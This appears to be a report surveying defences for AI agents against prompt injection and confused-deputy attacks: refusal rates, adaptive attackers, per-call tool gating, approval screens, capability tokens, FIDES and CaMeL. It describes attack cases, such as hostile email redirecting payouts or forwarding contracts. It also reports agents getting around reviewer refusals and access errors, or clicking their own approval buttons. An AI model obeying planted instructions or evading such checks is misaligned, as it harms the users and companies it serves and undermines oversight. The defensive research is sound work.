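The US standards agency NIST is considering many of the same components. According to Hartman, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 that names candidates for agent identity: SPIFFE, OAuth 2.0 and zero-trust architecture, in which a system checks every request instead of trusting its own network. He takes this as support for his broker, but the paper supports only his choice of components, because it lists standards under consideration and doesn't endorse any particular design.

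### Knowing which agent it is

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a service that checks companies' cloud systems for weaknesses, had a confused deputy flaw in which no one's identity was in doubt. Customers deliberately gave the service broad access to their systems. According to Hartman, two other instructors reported in February 2024 that it could, under certain conditions, disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

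Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may perform the action for a given person or task. Suppose the employee's mail assistant has a SPIFFE certificate, a named owner, a token that lasts one minute and a log that records both user and agent. A stranger's email could still get it to forward the contracts. These controls would help the company find out faster whose assistant sent them and would leave no long-lived key to steal, but they wouldn't make the mail service reject the request.

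## Can the model be relied on to refuse, and what does a check outside it add?

If a stranger's email tells an employee's assistant to forward contracts, the mail service will accept the assistant's request, so the model is the last component that might refuse. In tests, the best current models refuse nearly all such instructions, though attackers who keep trying still get some through. Ordinary code outside the model can block a forbidden call every time, but only if someone has worked out beforehand which calls to forbid.

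### The case for the model as judge

A fixed rule compares values, whereas a model can take the whole conversation into account. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a draft to a supplier's lawyer, whose address appears only in an email from the supplier. The stranger's address also appears only in an outside email. A rule against new addresses blocks both messages, and without the rule both go out. A model can connect the lawyer's address to the employee's request, but nothing in that request explains the stranger's address.

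OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes a test of this kind of judgment. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak, 18.8% of the time. Its successor, Astra, did so 3.4% of the time. When OpenAI also gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

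The policy reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but Astra's data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The policy is text added to the model's input, so stopping still depends on the model. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, and rates in everyday use are probably lower.

### How often models follow planted instructions

Gray Swan, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents through the content they read. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants in one contest launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The contest also tested whether attackers could keep the user from noticing. The research paper on the contest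 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and US.

Developers now test new models on attacks collected from these contests. They usually report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

| Model | Results published | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
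| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July figures come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September figures come from OpenAI's report on Astra. The December figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also runs private evaluations for AI companies.

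GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, probably because the two companies used different sets of attacks or different settings. It is safer to compare models only within the same month's results. Even so, the improvement since earlier models is large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% of the time within 100.

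If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the rate for 15 attempts would be about 3.0%, but the reported rate was 2.0%. The model is probably more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others, so repeated attempts mostly succeed in the same few scenarios. An attacker who found one of these would succeed more often than average.

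The attack success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered that 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A company that uses an agent to operate employees' computers would learn little from the coding result.

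The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent test scenarios. The result is impressive, but zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2.3%. Attackers will also try attacks the testers didn't think of.

A particular company's chance of suffering a breach also depends on how many people attack it, how skilled they are, and what the agent can reach. None of these figures measures that chance, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about OpenAI's tests.

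### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests how a model handles methods that testers already know, but real attackers can study why an attempt failed and change it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection, and later tests had similar results.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easier when the secret is a fixed string that code can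 search for, such as a password. Code would have more trouble recognising a contract that the model had paraphrased.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. It did very well in Gray Swan's tracker, where attackers had only 15 attempts.

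Developers use adaptive attackers too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker it built to find weaknesses in its models and train them against those weaknesses, partly because the commonly used tests had become too easy for its latest models. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injection attempts that a model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. This is real progress, but a stranger whose first email fails can easily send another.

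Injection rates also don't cover people who ask an agent for something they aren't allowed to have. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked agents they didn't own to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails, without hiding any instructions. The agents carried out most of these requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious.

People who can talk to an agent can rephrase a refused request. Cisco tested 15 models with prompts sent directly by the user, and SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% of the time in longer conversations. These models are older, but the Instagram attackers could also have tried again if the assistant had refused them.

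### Tool menus and argument values

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) assumes that some injections will succeed and examines what the harness does with the resulting tool call. It distinguishes two controls. Tool gating, which the paper calls capability gating, determines in advance which tools an agent may use. Per-call authorization determines, outside the model, whether a specific tool call may proceed with its actual arguments.

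An operator who gives an agent a refund tool has decided that the agent may issue refunds. Whether a particular refund should be allowed depends on the amount and the recipient. Many harnesses also check the format of the arguments, but that check won't catch an attacker's account number, which has the same format as a customer's.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three toolkits for building agents:

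- LangChain and its companion LangGraph take the tool's name from the model's output, look it up and run the tool. They usually check the format of the input first. Developers can add code that observes each call or a step that asks a person for approval, but by default nothing has to approve the values before the tool runs.
- LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and passes on the arguments as the model wrote them. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex tells the model so, and doesn't treat the call as a security event.
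- The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe's payment services. An operator can limit the agent to certain actions and restrict the permissions of its key. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies.

So all three have tool gating, but by default none checks whether the argument values in each call are authorized. Dantuluri and Sundi likewise found that LangGraph's defaults let a hijacked agent's calls through. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present the missing check as a vulnerability in the products, because their design leaves it to the developer. He didn't examine Stripe's remote server, which may have checks of its own.

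The missing check matters more if models often write unauthorised calls. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time on average, and the 12 cheaper models attempted it 60.3% of the time. These rates measure attempts, not breaches, because the test environment prevented any real payment or leak.

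Results varied widely within both groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted the action, while GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air always did. The group averages have no confidence intervals, and Mellafe Zuvic assigned models to the cheaper group by their cost and suitability for heavy traffic, without knowing which ones companies use. Still, a company that answers thousands of customers a day has good reason to choose a cheap model, and the low rates in the latest safety reports are mostly for expensive ones.

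The wording of the attack made a large difference too. In a separate comparison, Gemma 3 12B never followed a crude instruction but attempted the same action 57.1% of the time when the action seemed to be part of the task. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100%. A company that tested Gemma only with crude attacks would have concluded it was safe.

### A payout request at the gate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. It checks each tool call against a policy written by the operator, then allows or denies the call without using a language model to decide.

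In his main example, an agent works for a merchant and can issue refunds and change the account that receives the merchant's income. The only verified account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`. Hostile text leads the model to write this call:

```
update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")
```

With LangChain's default settings, the harness makes the change, and the merchant's income would go to the attacker. ScopeGate puts the call through these stages:

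1. **Tool.** The policy includes `update_payout_account`, so the call continues. ScopeGate would deny a tool that the policy didn't mention.
2. **Argument values.** The policy permits only `acct_MERCHANT_001` as the account. ScopeGate denies the call here, and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** This stage applies to payments and refunds. If the policy capped refunds at €500 and the model proposed one of €4,800 to a genuine customer, ScopeGate would deny it here.
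4. **Replay key.** Calls that change something may need a key supplied by trusted software, so that a payment service can recognise a repeated request and not pay twice. ScopeGate denies the call if the key is missing.
5. **Default deny.** Only a call that passes every applicable stage can run. If the check itself produces an error, ScopeGate denies the call.

ScopeGate gives the same result whether the model wrote the attacker's account number because of a hostile email or because of a flaw that someone planted during training. But an attacker must not be able to change the policy through the model, so Mellafe Zuvic requires that the policy stay fixed throughout the conversation and that no part of it come from a model's output, even indirectly.

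He tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared attacks, including misspelled tool names, invisible characters in account numbers and odd amounts of money. The final version allowed none of them. The tests exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results. Checking whether an amount exceeds the ceiling doesn't catch this value, because the comparison is false. The final version requires a finite amount between zero and the ceiling.

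In a second test, another language model received the reason for each denial and had 40 rounds to get an unauthorised call past ScopeGate. It made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. Of the rest, nine were malformed and two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed.

These zeros mean something different from the zero in Anthropic's browser tests, because a model may refuse an instruction once and follow it the next time, while ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy. Repeating a denied call achieves nothing, so an attacker has to find a mistake in the code or the policy. Forty rounds against one attacker is a fairly short search for such mistakes.

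The evidence is also limited because one independent researcher wrote the gate, the attacks and the test scenarios, and the comparison of attack wordings tested only one way of delivering the hostile text. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test of normal use, but ten calls are too few to show how often it would block legitimate calls in a real business.

The operator also has to write the policy by hand. This is easy for a merchant with one payout account, but a refund agent may need to pay thousands of customers. Its list would have to come from the company's order records and stay up to date. Mellafe Zuvic excludes attacks on the list itself. If a fraudster persuades the accounts department to register his bank details as a supplier's, ScopeGate will treat them as verified.

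The published procedure has two further gaps. It checks only the arguments that the policy restricts, so a policy that limits an email's recipients leaves its text unrestricted. The money ceiling applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of €480 would all pass under a €500 ceiling and cost €4,800. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which two agents each stay within their own limit but together exceed what the company authorised. A running total shared by all the agents would prevent both overruns.

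### Checking the user's permission at the tool

ScopeGate's procedure also doesn't check who is asking. If its policy lets a payroll assistant read every employee's salary, any employee who can use the assistant can ask for a colleague's. To prevent this, the tool or the service behind it should check the permissions of the person making the request.

Quarkslab's repaired medical tool compared the patient number with the logged-in user. The harness has to take the user's identity from the login session, because a model could write any name. The service then checks whether that user may access that record and refuses if not. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, such a check would have protected the owner's email no matter how harmless the request sounded.

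A user's permissions can also change between the request and the action. In the Biometric Update example about Emily's dashboard, the service that grants access therefore checks that she is still eligible. It also takes the account and access level from the approved record rather than from the agent.

None of this stops the stranger who emails the mail assistant, because the employee is allowed to read the contracts and send mail. A list of permitted recipients may help. The table compares the two checks on three calls, assuming the company lets its assistant read all salaries and send mail only to existing customers.

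| What happens | Check on the user's permission | Check on argument values |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for a colleague's salary | Refuses | Allows |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send him a contract | Allows | Refuses |
| A customer's email makes the assistant send her another customer's contract | Allows | Allows |

In the last case, the employee is allowed to send the contract and the customer is a permitted recipient, so a company could run both checks and still leak the contract. Preventing this requires a rule about which information may go to which recipient.

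### Asking a person to approve

A person could notice that a contract is about to go to the wrong customer, if the approval screen makes that clear. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four designs for that screen. The simplest omits the call's arguments, and the second shows them. The third adds the relevant policy and a chronological log of earlier actions. The fourth organises the same facts around the combined consequence of the actions.

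For the leaked contract, the simplest screen might read "The assistant wants to send an email". A screen that included the arguments would also show the employee the customer's address and the name of the attached file, but both might look routine. The log would show the assistant opening the other customer's folder, perhaps twenty lines earlier. The fourth design could combine these details into one sentence, such as "This will send Company A's contract to Company B".

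People often approve agent actions they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the excessive actions that appeared in permission prompts, depending on the permission system. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, but even the lowest rate is high for a last line of defence.

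The participants who approved most had written their own permission policies. This may not be a flaw in the policies, because these participants saw only the actions that their policies referred to them. But the policies also blocked less excessive behaviour overall. In the first 94 participants, they blocked 25 percentage points less than a system that relied on prompts (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Ordinary users may therefore struggle to write the kind of policy that ScopeGate needs.

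Frequent prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

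Some developers therefore reduce the number of approval prompts by learning from a user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to finish a job. Software that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could give an agent more freedom when the user has merely stopped reading the prompts.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee in the same study refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. OpenAI tested for this in Codex, its coding agent, which can use a second model to review risky commands. After the reviewer refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. But when the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the workplace software, Astra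 looked for another way in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual outside safeguards, and most of the situations were low-stakes.

Approval also has to come from someone other than the agent. An agent that controls a logged-in browser may be able to click the "approve" button on a web page. The log would then record the employee's approval, although the employee had never seen the request. Using a second model as the reviewer avoids this problem and causes no fatigue, but the check still depends on a model's judgment, which hostile text could also mislead.

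### Separating the draft from the change

In network operations, an agent might read a fault report and change settings on live equipment. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes a "propose-commit split" for such agents. The model can investigate and draft a change but cannot apply it. A separate gate tests the draft against written rules, requires a person's approval for changes that could do widespread damage, and introduces them in stages so that engineers can undo them.

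A reviewer who approves a draft of the settings changes can see exactly which settings will change, which a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show. The gate must apply exactly the draft that was approved. Otherwise, the agent could edit the draft after approval, and the gate would apply changes the reviewer hadn't approved.

The gate can still rely on bad information. An attacker who can influence the network's logs and measurements might make a harmful change look successful in its first stage. Attackers may also want the gate or the agent to refuse too much. They can fill an agent's reference material with documents that make it keep refusing, which delays repairs during an emergency. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), the survey behind Help Net Security's article, therefore proposes explicit limits on excessive blocking as well as on unsafe tool calls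 and attempts to bypass the gate.

The split works well for network settings because engineers can compare two versions and restore the old one. An assistant can also hold an email as a draft, but once the email is sent, nobody can undo the disclosure. Help Net Security considers read-only agents low-risk. That depends on whether they have another way to send information out, as Copilot did in EchoLeak when it put private data into an image's URL.

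### How strict should the rules be?

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends combining these methods. Some rules block dangerous actions, others approve low-risk ones automatically, and a person decides the rest. Operators sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether it could be reversed. Categories that are too broad cause the rules to block safe actions, while categories that are too fine become a burden to maintain.

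Suppose the company lets its mail assistant write only to existing customers. This stops the stranger, but it also stops the assistant from answering a new customer's first enquiry. The company could allow replies to anyone who has written in, but that would include the stranger. The company could forbid attachments to new addresses, but the assistant could still paste a contract into the body. An employee could approve every message to a new address, which might work for three a day but probably not for a hundred.

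The company might then have a model decide which new addresses look suspicious enough for an employee to review. This would be convenient, and the model would usually be right, but whether the contract leaves the company would again depend on how a model interprets a stranger's email. That risk is more acceptable for ordinary correspondence than for payout accounts or password resets, where a single mistake can be very expensive and the company can decide by checking a short list or existing records instead.

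## How far can capabilities and information-flow tracking solve the problem?

If a customer's email gets an employee's assistant to reply with another customer's contract, the reply can pass checks on both the employee's permissions and the permitted recipients. Capabilities can help by limiting the access the agent has during a task, and information-flow tracking by recording where each piece of information came from and who may read it. Both can give guarantees that don't depend on the model's judgment, but somebody first has to turn the user's request into exact permissions.

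### References for a single task

Hardy's remedy was for the customer to hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A harness can do the same for an agent. If an employee asks for a summary of this morning's mail, the harness can give the agent one reference to those messages and another to the employee's screen, instead of a token for the whole mailbox. A stranger's instruction to forward a contract then fails, because the agent has no reference for the contract or for sending mail. If the employee asks the assistant to write to a particular lawyer, the harness can add a reference that sends mail only to that lawyer.

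The model should see only labels, such as "message 3", while the harness keeps the references themselves, so that the model can't leak them.

Miller and colleagues describe two features of capability systems that would help when agents delegate. First, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, so an agent that reads invoices can't send requests to the finance agent unless somebody has connected them. Second, access can end when the task does. For example, a harness can give a sub-agent a reference to a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to a mailbox, and switch the forwarder off if the user cancels the task. The sub-agent's reference then stops working, as do any copies it passed on.

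### Tokens that holders can only narrow

Software usually has to send credentials between companies as strings. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are credential strings that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. They use a keyed hash, H, which combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can reverse.

1. The mail service writes "employee's mailbox" and computes s₀ = H(K, "employee's mailbox"), where only the service knows the key K. It gives the text and s₀ to the harness.
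2. The harness adds "read only" and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "read only"). It passes both texts and s₁ to an orchestrating agent, but keeps s₀.
3. The orchestrator adds "today's messages only" and computes s₂ = H(s₁, "today's messages only"). It passes all three texts and s₂ to a sub-agent.

When the sub-agent presents the token, the mail service recomputes the codes from K, checks that the last one is s₂, and then enforces both restrictions. The sub-agent can add a restriction of its own, but it can't remove the date restriction, because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂.

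Biscuit tokens do the same job with public-key signatures. Each holder receives a one-time key to sign the next set of restrictions, and passes on a new key in its place. Any service can check a Biscuit with the issuer's public key, but checking a macaroon requires the secret K.

Neither kind of token determines how narrow a grant should be. A hijacked orchestrator could skip step 3 and pass s₁ to the sub-agent, which could then read the whole mailbox. The harness's "read only" restriction would still apply.

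### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of narrowing to agents that delegate work. Ordinary code outside the model checks each action, as in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker. DelegateGuard also labels the data that agents handle, so a grant can specify which data may go where.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker. Their grants look like this:

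| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting worker |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The orchestrator | The worker |
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations ("sinks") | The user, internal systems | The user |
| Remaining delegation depth | At least 1 | Lower than the orchestrator's |
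| Revoked? | No | No |

The worker's purpose must fall within the orchestrator's. If L, O and S are the sets of labels, operations and destinations, and d is the remaining depth, the other conditions are

L(worker) ⊆ L(orchestrator), O(worker) ⊆ O(orchestrator), S(worker) ⊆ S(orchestrator), d(worker) < d(orchestrator).

A hidden clause in the contract contains an instruction to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks the transfer because the worker may send data only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to create a grant that includes the outside address, DelegateGuard rejects the grant before the worker starts. If the user cancels the task, revoking the orchestrator's grant also disables the worker's.

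Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on five kinds of office work. It reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and with it in place the agents completed all 45 ordinary workflows. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent is supposed to post a comment that outsiders can read. The benchmark has nine attacked runs for each kind of work, so every attacked code review leaked. The overall leak rate of 20% therefore depends on how many of the chosen tasks had a public destination.

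Most of the improvement doesn't require such a detailed grant. In a separate test with scripted agents, a plain list of permitted destinations also cut leaks to 20%. The rest of the grant helps with other attacks:

| Attack | List of destinations | DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Send data to a destination outside the grant | Blocks | Blocks |
| Give a sub-agent more authority than its parent has | Has no rule for this | Blocks |
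| Act after the user cancels the task | Allows | Blocks |
| Send the wrong data to a permitted destination | Allows | Blocks |
| Leak through a permitted destination that outsiders can read | Allows | Allows |

Simple label tracking doesn't handle delegation or cancellation either, because a label on the data doesn't record who has the authority to send it or whether the user has withdrawn that authority.

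### Why a monitor that ignores content must allow some leaks

The paper proves that no better version of the same check could stop the code-review leaks. Its Proposition 1 covers any monitor that decides by a grant's holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and history, and ignores the message's content and length.

Suppose the review agent may post comments on a public project, and the monitor allows it to post "Please rename this variable". A hijacked agent then posts a comment that reveals an unpatched security flaw. The holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and grant are all the same, so the monitor receives the same information and must allow this comment too. Anyone who visits the project can then read about the flaw. The argument applies to any permitted destination that outsiders can read.

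The benchmark's code-review task involves posting public comments about data labelled as an unpatched flaw, so its grant has to permit that label. A stricter grant could keep such data out of public comments, but it would also block the task. In some of the attacks, the agent also declared that its message carried no sensitive label, and the prototype accepted the declaration.

Checking the content would catch these leaks but can block legitimate work. In the tests, a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of the five ordinary tasks, including ones that properly reported the secret to the user. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest checking content only at destinations outsiders can read, which seems sensible, but they leave this to future work.

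### Attacks that capabilities miss

Rajani and colleagues found a more basic limit in 2016. They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected item, either the attacker cannot change what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same value there directly.

Capabilities stop Hardy's customer because he can't supply a reference to BILL. But a deputy's job often requires it to have a reference to something valuable, and the attacker may only need to influence what the deputy writes there. In one of the paper's examples, a privileged program copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location. In another, the attacker sets a true-or-false value that determines which of two numbers the program writes. The attacker doesn't name the protected item in either example, so checking who supplied the reference doesn't detect the attack.

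A finance agent could fail in the same way. To keep supplier records up to date, it needs a capability for them. A fraudster sends an invoice with a new bank account number, and the agent uses the correct capability to write that number into the correct supplier's record.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if neither the privileged code nor its initial memory contains a reference to a protected item that the attacker couldn't write to directly. Under this restriction, Hardy's compiler couldn't keep its reference to STAT, and the finance agent couldn't update supplier records. The researchers acknowledge that the restrictions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

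Provenance tracking needs fewer restrictions. It labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and prevents untrusted values from reaching protected items. If it follows only direct copying, it still needs some restrictions on the program and its starting memory to prevent every attack. Those restrictions become unnecessary if it also records which values determined the path the program took.

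But full tracking also stops harmless programs, because it blocks all untrusted influence, even when there is no attacker. Some influence is legitimate. In a version of the compiler story where customers pay for each compilation, for example, a longer source file should produce a larger bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a step as "endorsed", meaning that the outside influence is intended. An agent's user does something similar in ordinary language by telling the agent to follow a recipe.

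The proofs are about a small programming language in which every influence is visible, which isn't true of a language model.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), assumes that everything in a model's context may have influenced its output. It gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. If a model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. If it combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may read the result.

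These labels can catch the email that asks for another customer's contract. Call the two customers A and B. The employee and A may read A's email, and the employee and B may read B's contract, so the permitted readers of anything based on both are

{employee, A} ∩ {employee, B} = {employee}.

FIDES would therefore block sending the result to A, even though A is an existing customer and the employee is allowed to read the contract. FIDES also requires actions with consequences to come from a trusted context.

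Applied strictly, that second rule would stop an assistant from sending anything after it had read a single outside email. FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. If the user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it works like this:

1. The main model calls the tool that reads the emails. FIDES stores their text and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#emails`.
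2. The main model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise `#emails`. FIDES stores the result as `#summary`.
3. The main model sends `#summary` to the colleague named in the user's request.

A stranger's email can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add another tool call, because the main model never reads the email.

Some tasks depend on what the emails say. If the user asks for a calendar entry whenever someone requests a meeting, the main model has to know whether anyone has requested one. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, which is too short to contain an instruction. The stranger can still cause a false yes and supply false details for the meeting.

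FIDES stops an agent from copying secrets directly, but someone who can see the agent's actions may still infer something about what it read. For example, an outsider who sees that the agent booked a meeting could guess that an email had asked for one. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean forbidding almost all publicly visible actions after the agent had read something confidential.

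### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) writes its whole plan before reading any outside data. CaMeL and FIDES both build on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that chooses actions from the model that reads untrusted text.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request and descriptions of the tools. A quarantined model with no tools reads outside text when the program needs it to. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

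For a summary of the morning's mail, the program might be:

```
mail = read_inbox(date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mail)
show_user(summary)
```

The program doesn't send anything, so a stranger's email can't make it forward a contract. If the program contains an "if" statement, outside data may determine which branch runs but can't add a branch.

This guarantee covers less when the user's task involves sending data. If the user asks the assistant to answer the morning's emails, the program has to include a call that sends replies, and the quarantined model may write them. A stranger's email could then influence a reply without changing the program, and CaMeL would depend on its security policy to prevent a leak.

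*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how much each part contributes. The study examined 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading generally stops it. In the other 47, the plan already contained actions that the attacker could use.

### The cost in completed tasks

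Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The completion rates below are simple averages over the four environments, measured without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
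| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The counts exclude attacks that the benchmark wrongly recorded as successful. Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the lost tasks, but the agent still could not complete many of them. A stronger model helped, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

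In the tests that produced the zeros, Costa and colleagues treated a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the hostile text would be. A company has to decide which of its data to distrust without that knowledge.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance". Later tests suggest a larger loss in performance. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 or 34 of the 48 runs with policy checks off, depending on the model, but only 18 with checks on, whichever model was used. *AutoDojo* (2026) rated CaMeL the most effective overall of the defences it tested, but CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

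Better models reduce one part of this loss in task success. CaMeL's planner must write a program to handle data it hasn't seen, which is hard for a weak model. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. But a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. This caused many of FIDES's banking failures, where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that FIDES correctly treated as untrusted.

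These systems also need more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen. Running 17 computer-use tasks five times each cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Adding consistency checks to CaMeL raised its cost to between $11.57 and $18.37. These costs may be acceptable when an agent makes a payment but are harder to justify when it handles routine mail.

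### When secure agents talk to each other

CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

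The planning models in the orchestrator and the database agent never received the planted text. But the orchestrator's program copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the orchestrator as requests from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added an email to the attacker.

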